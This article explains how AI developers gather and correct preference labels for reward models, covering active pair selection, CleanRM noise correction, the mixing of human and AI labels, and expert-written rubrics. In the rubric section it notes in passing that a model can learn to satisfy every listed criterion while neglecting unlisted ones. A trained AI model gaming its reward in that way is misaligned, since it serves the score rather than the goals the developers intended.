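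Routing can also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to score them much higher than shorter ones. These pairs will then look like easy cases, and people will check few of them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people review a sample of the confident labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For 100,000 comparisons, that is fewer than 100 labels, which is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding but could easily miss a 6-point bias.

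### Choosing which answers to compare

A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing more informative pairs to label, a technique called active selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. They used a reward model to estimate how good each answer was and how uncertain that estimate was, then picked two answers for labelling based on these estimates. Each new batch of labels improved the estimates.

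The most successful rules picked one answer that was probably good and one that was probably bad. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons did better on benchmarks than models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. Picking the pair with the greatest uncertainty worked worse than picking at random. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 2, where the reward models learned very little from near ties.

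Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 actively selected comparisons, to match the full dataset, so the saving was one-third rather than five-sixths. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for reward models than a large difference in quality.

A language model supplied all the labels in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the saving would be the same with human labels. The saving would matter with human labels because avoiding 50,000 of them at $5.64 each saves $282,000. Avoiding 50,000 AI labels at a cent each saves only $500, which might not cover the cost of generating 30 answers to every prompt.

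Another way to choose which answers to compare is a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess that pairs competitors with similar records. The best method in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combined this format with an estimate of how much each comparison would reveal. It clearly outperformed random pairing when the budget for labels was small.

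Some developers label pairs without a judge. They take answers to the same prompt from a large and a small model in the same family and assume the large model's answer is better. In tests by Melikidze and colleagues, this worked very well for training a language model directly on the pairs, but produced much worse reward models than random selection did. According to the same paper, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used this approach.

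### Learning from a few trusted labels

Instead of choosing which pairs people should judge, a developer can use a small set of trusted labels to estimate the errors in a much larger set. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up (1) or thumbs-down (0). For each answer, they estimate two error rates: μ, the chance that a good answer receives a 0, and ν, the chance that a bad answer receives a 1. They then correct the recorded rating, r:

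corrected rating = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes about 1.14 and a recorded 0 becomes about −0.29. These values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but they are right on average. A good answer receives a 1 in 90% of cases and a 0 in the other 10%, so its corrected ratings average 1. The corrected ratings of a bad answer average 0.

The method matches noisy ratings with trusted ratings of similar answers and looks for error rates that would make the two sets consistent. Because these rates can differ from answer to answer, the method could in principle correct bias as well as noise. For example, if an AI judge overrates long answers relative to the trusted ratings, the method could estimate a higher error rate ν for those answers.

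Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels in each of three datasets clean and corrupted the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety judgements, a reward model trained on the corrupted labels explained 65% of the variation in the true ratings, and CleanRM raised this to 80%. On HelpSteer, CleanRM raised the figure from below zero (worse than always guessing the average) to 34%. The best of the 20 alternative methods reached 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 29% on HelpSteer.

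These results come from simulated errors, which may be easier to correct than real ones. The "clean" labels were only the datasets' original labels, so if the people who wrote them favoured long answers, the method would restore that preference. The method doesn't yet work for comparisons, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

The benefit of combining labels depends on how often the AI labeller agrees with people. In the earlier $2,000 example, the developer could buy 950 human labels and 10,000 AI labels, with the AI labeller also judging the 950 pairs that people labelled. The developer can use those pairs to measure the AI labeller's 6-point bias, then subtract it from the result on the larger set. If the AI labeller agrees with people on 78% of pairs, the final error is about 1.5 points, hardly better than the 1.6 points from human labels alone. With 90% agreement, it falls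 to about 1.1 points. A reward model may gain more, because it can learn which types of answer the AI labeller misjudges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's textbook, cites work that proves under what conditions such combinations can recover people's true preferences.

### Experts write the criteria and AI applies them

With a rubric, a person writes down what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and a language model checks each answer against the list. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The criteria include strict rules, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and matters of judgement, such as using engaging language.

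Each criterion can have a weight. In one scheme for science questions, essential facts and other desirable features earn between 1 and 5 points, while common mistakes lose 1 or 2. Suppose a rubric has three desirable features worth 5, 3 and 1 points, and one mistake that loses 2. An answer with the first two features and the mistake scores 6 of the 9 possible points. Reinforcement learning then uses this score instead of one from a reward model.

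An expert's work goes further in a rubric than in comparisons, because a comparison covers only two answers, while a rubric can be used to score any number of answers to its prompt. For $127.50, the earlier estimate for an hour of a well-paid expert's time, a developer could buy 12 five-minute comparisons or, if a rubric takes an hour to write, one rubric. A language model could then use that rubric to score 1,000 answers for about $10 more. The expert also doesn't have to return when the model changes.

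Rubrics make it harder for a judge to reward length or confidence when a question has clear requirements. If the rubric asks for a different number of artefacts, an answer that lists four fails that criterion, however long it is. But the judge's preferences still affect the score for criteria like "engaging language", and a model can learn to satisfy every listed criterion while neglecting something the rubric's expert author forgot to include.

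Lambert reports that training with rubrics has improved models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Language models often write the rubrics as well as score answers against them, sometimes basing the rubrics on an ideal answer. This costs less, but a model's error about what makes a good answer can then affect both the criteria and the scoring.

### What leading developers do

AI feedback is now standard, but the leading companies still buy human preference data. Lambert says they treat this data as a "competitive moat", an advantage rivals can't easily copy, even though academic studies often find that AI labels work about as well. He says AI has largely replaced people as the source of written answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

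A few developers have described how they combine human and AI labels. NVIDIA has trained its Nemotron models on both human preferences bought from Scale AI and feedback from language models. Anthropic still uses a written constitution, but Lambert says its methods have changed substantially since 2022. Researchers have also built models specifically to judge answers, but few published training methods use them because the leading general models already judge answers well.

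Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human feedback later. Nobody has published a study explaining why the largest companies still pay for human feedback. Lambert suggests that human labels may give finer control over a product's behavior or a chatbot's personality. The advantage may also come partly from the prompts people write and the feedback they volunteer, which a developer doesn't get by having a language model judge existing answers.
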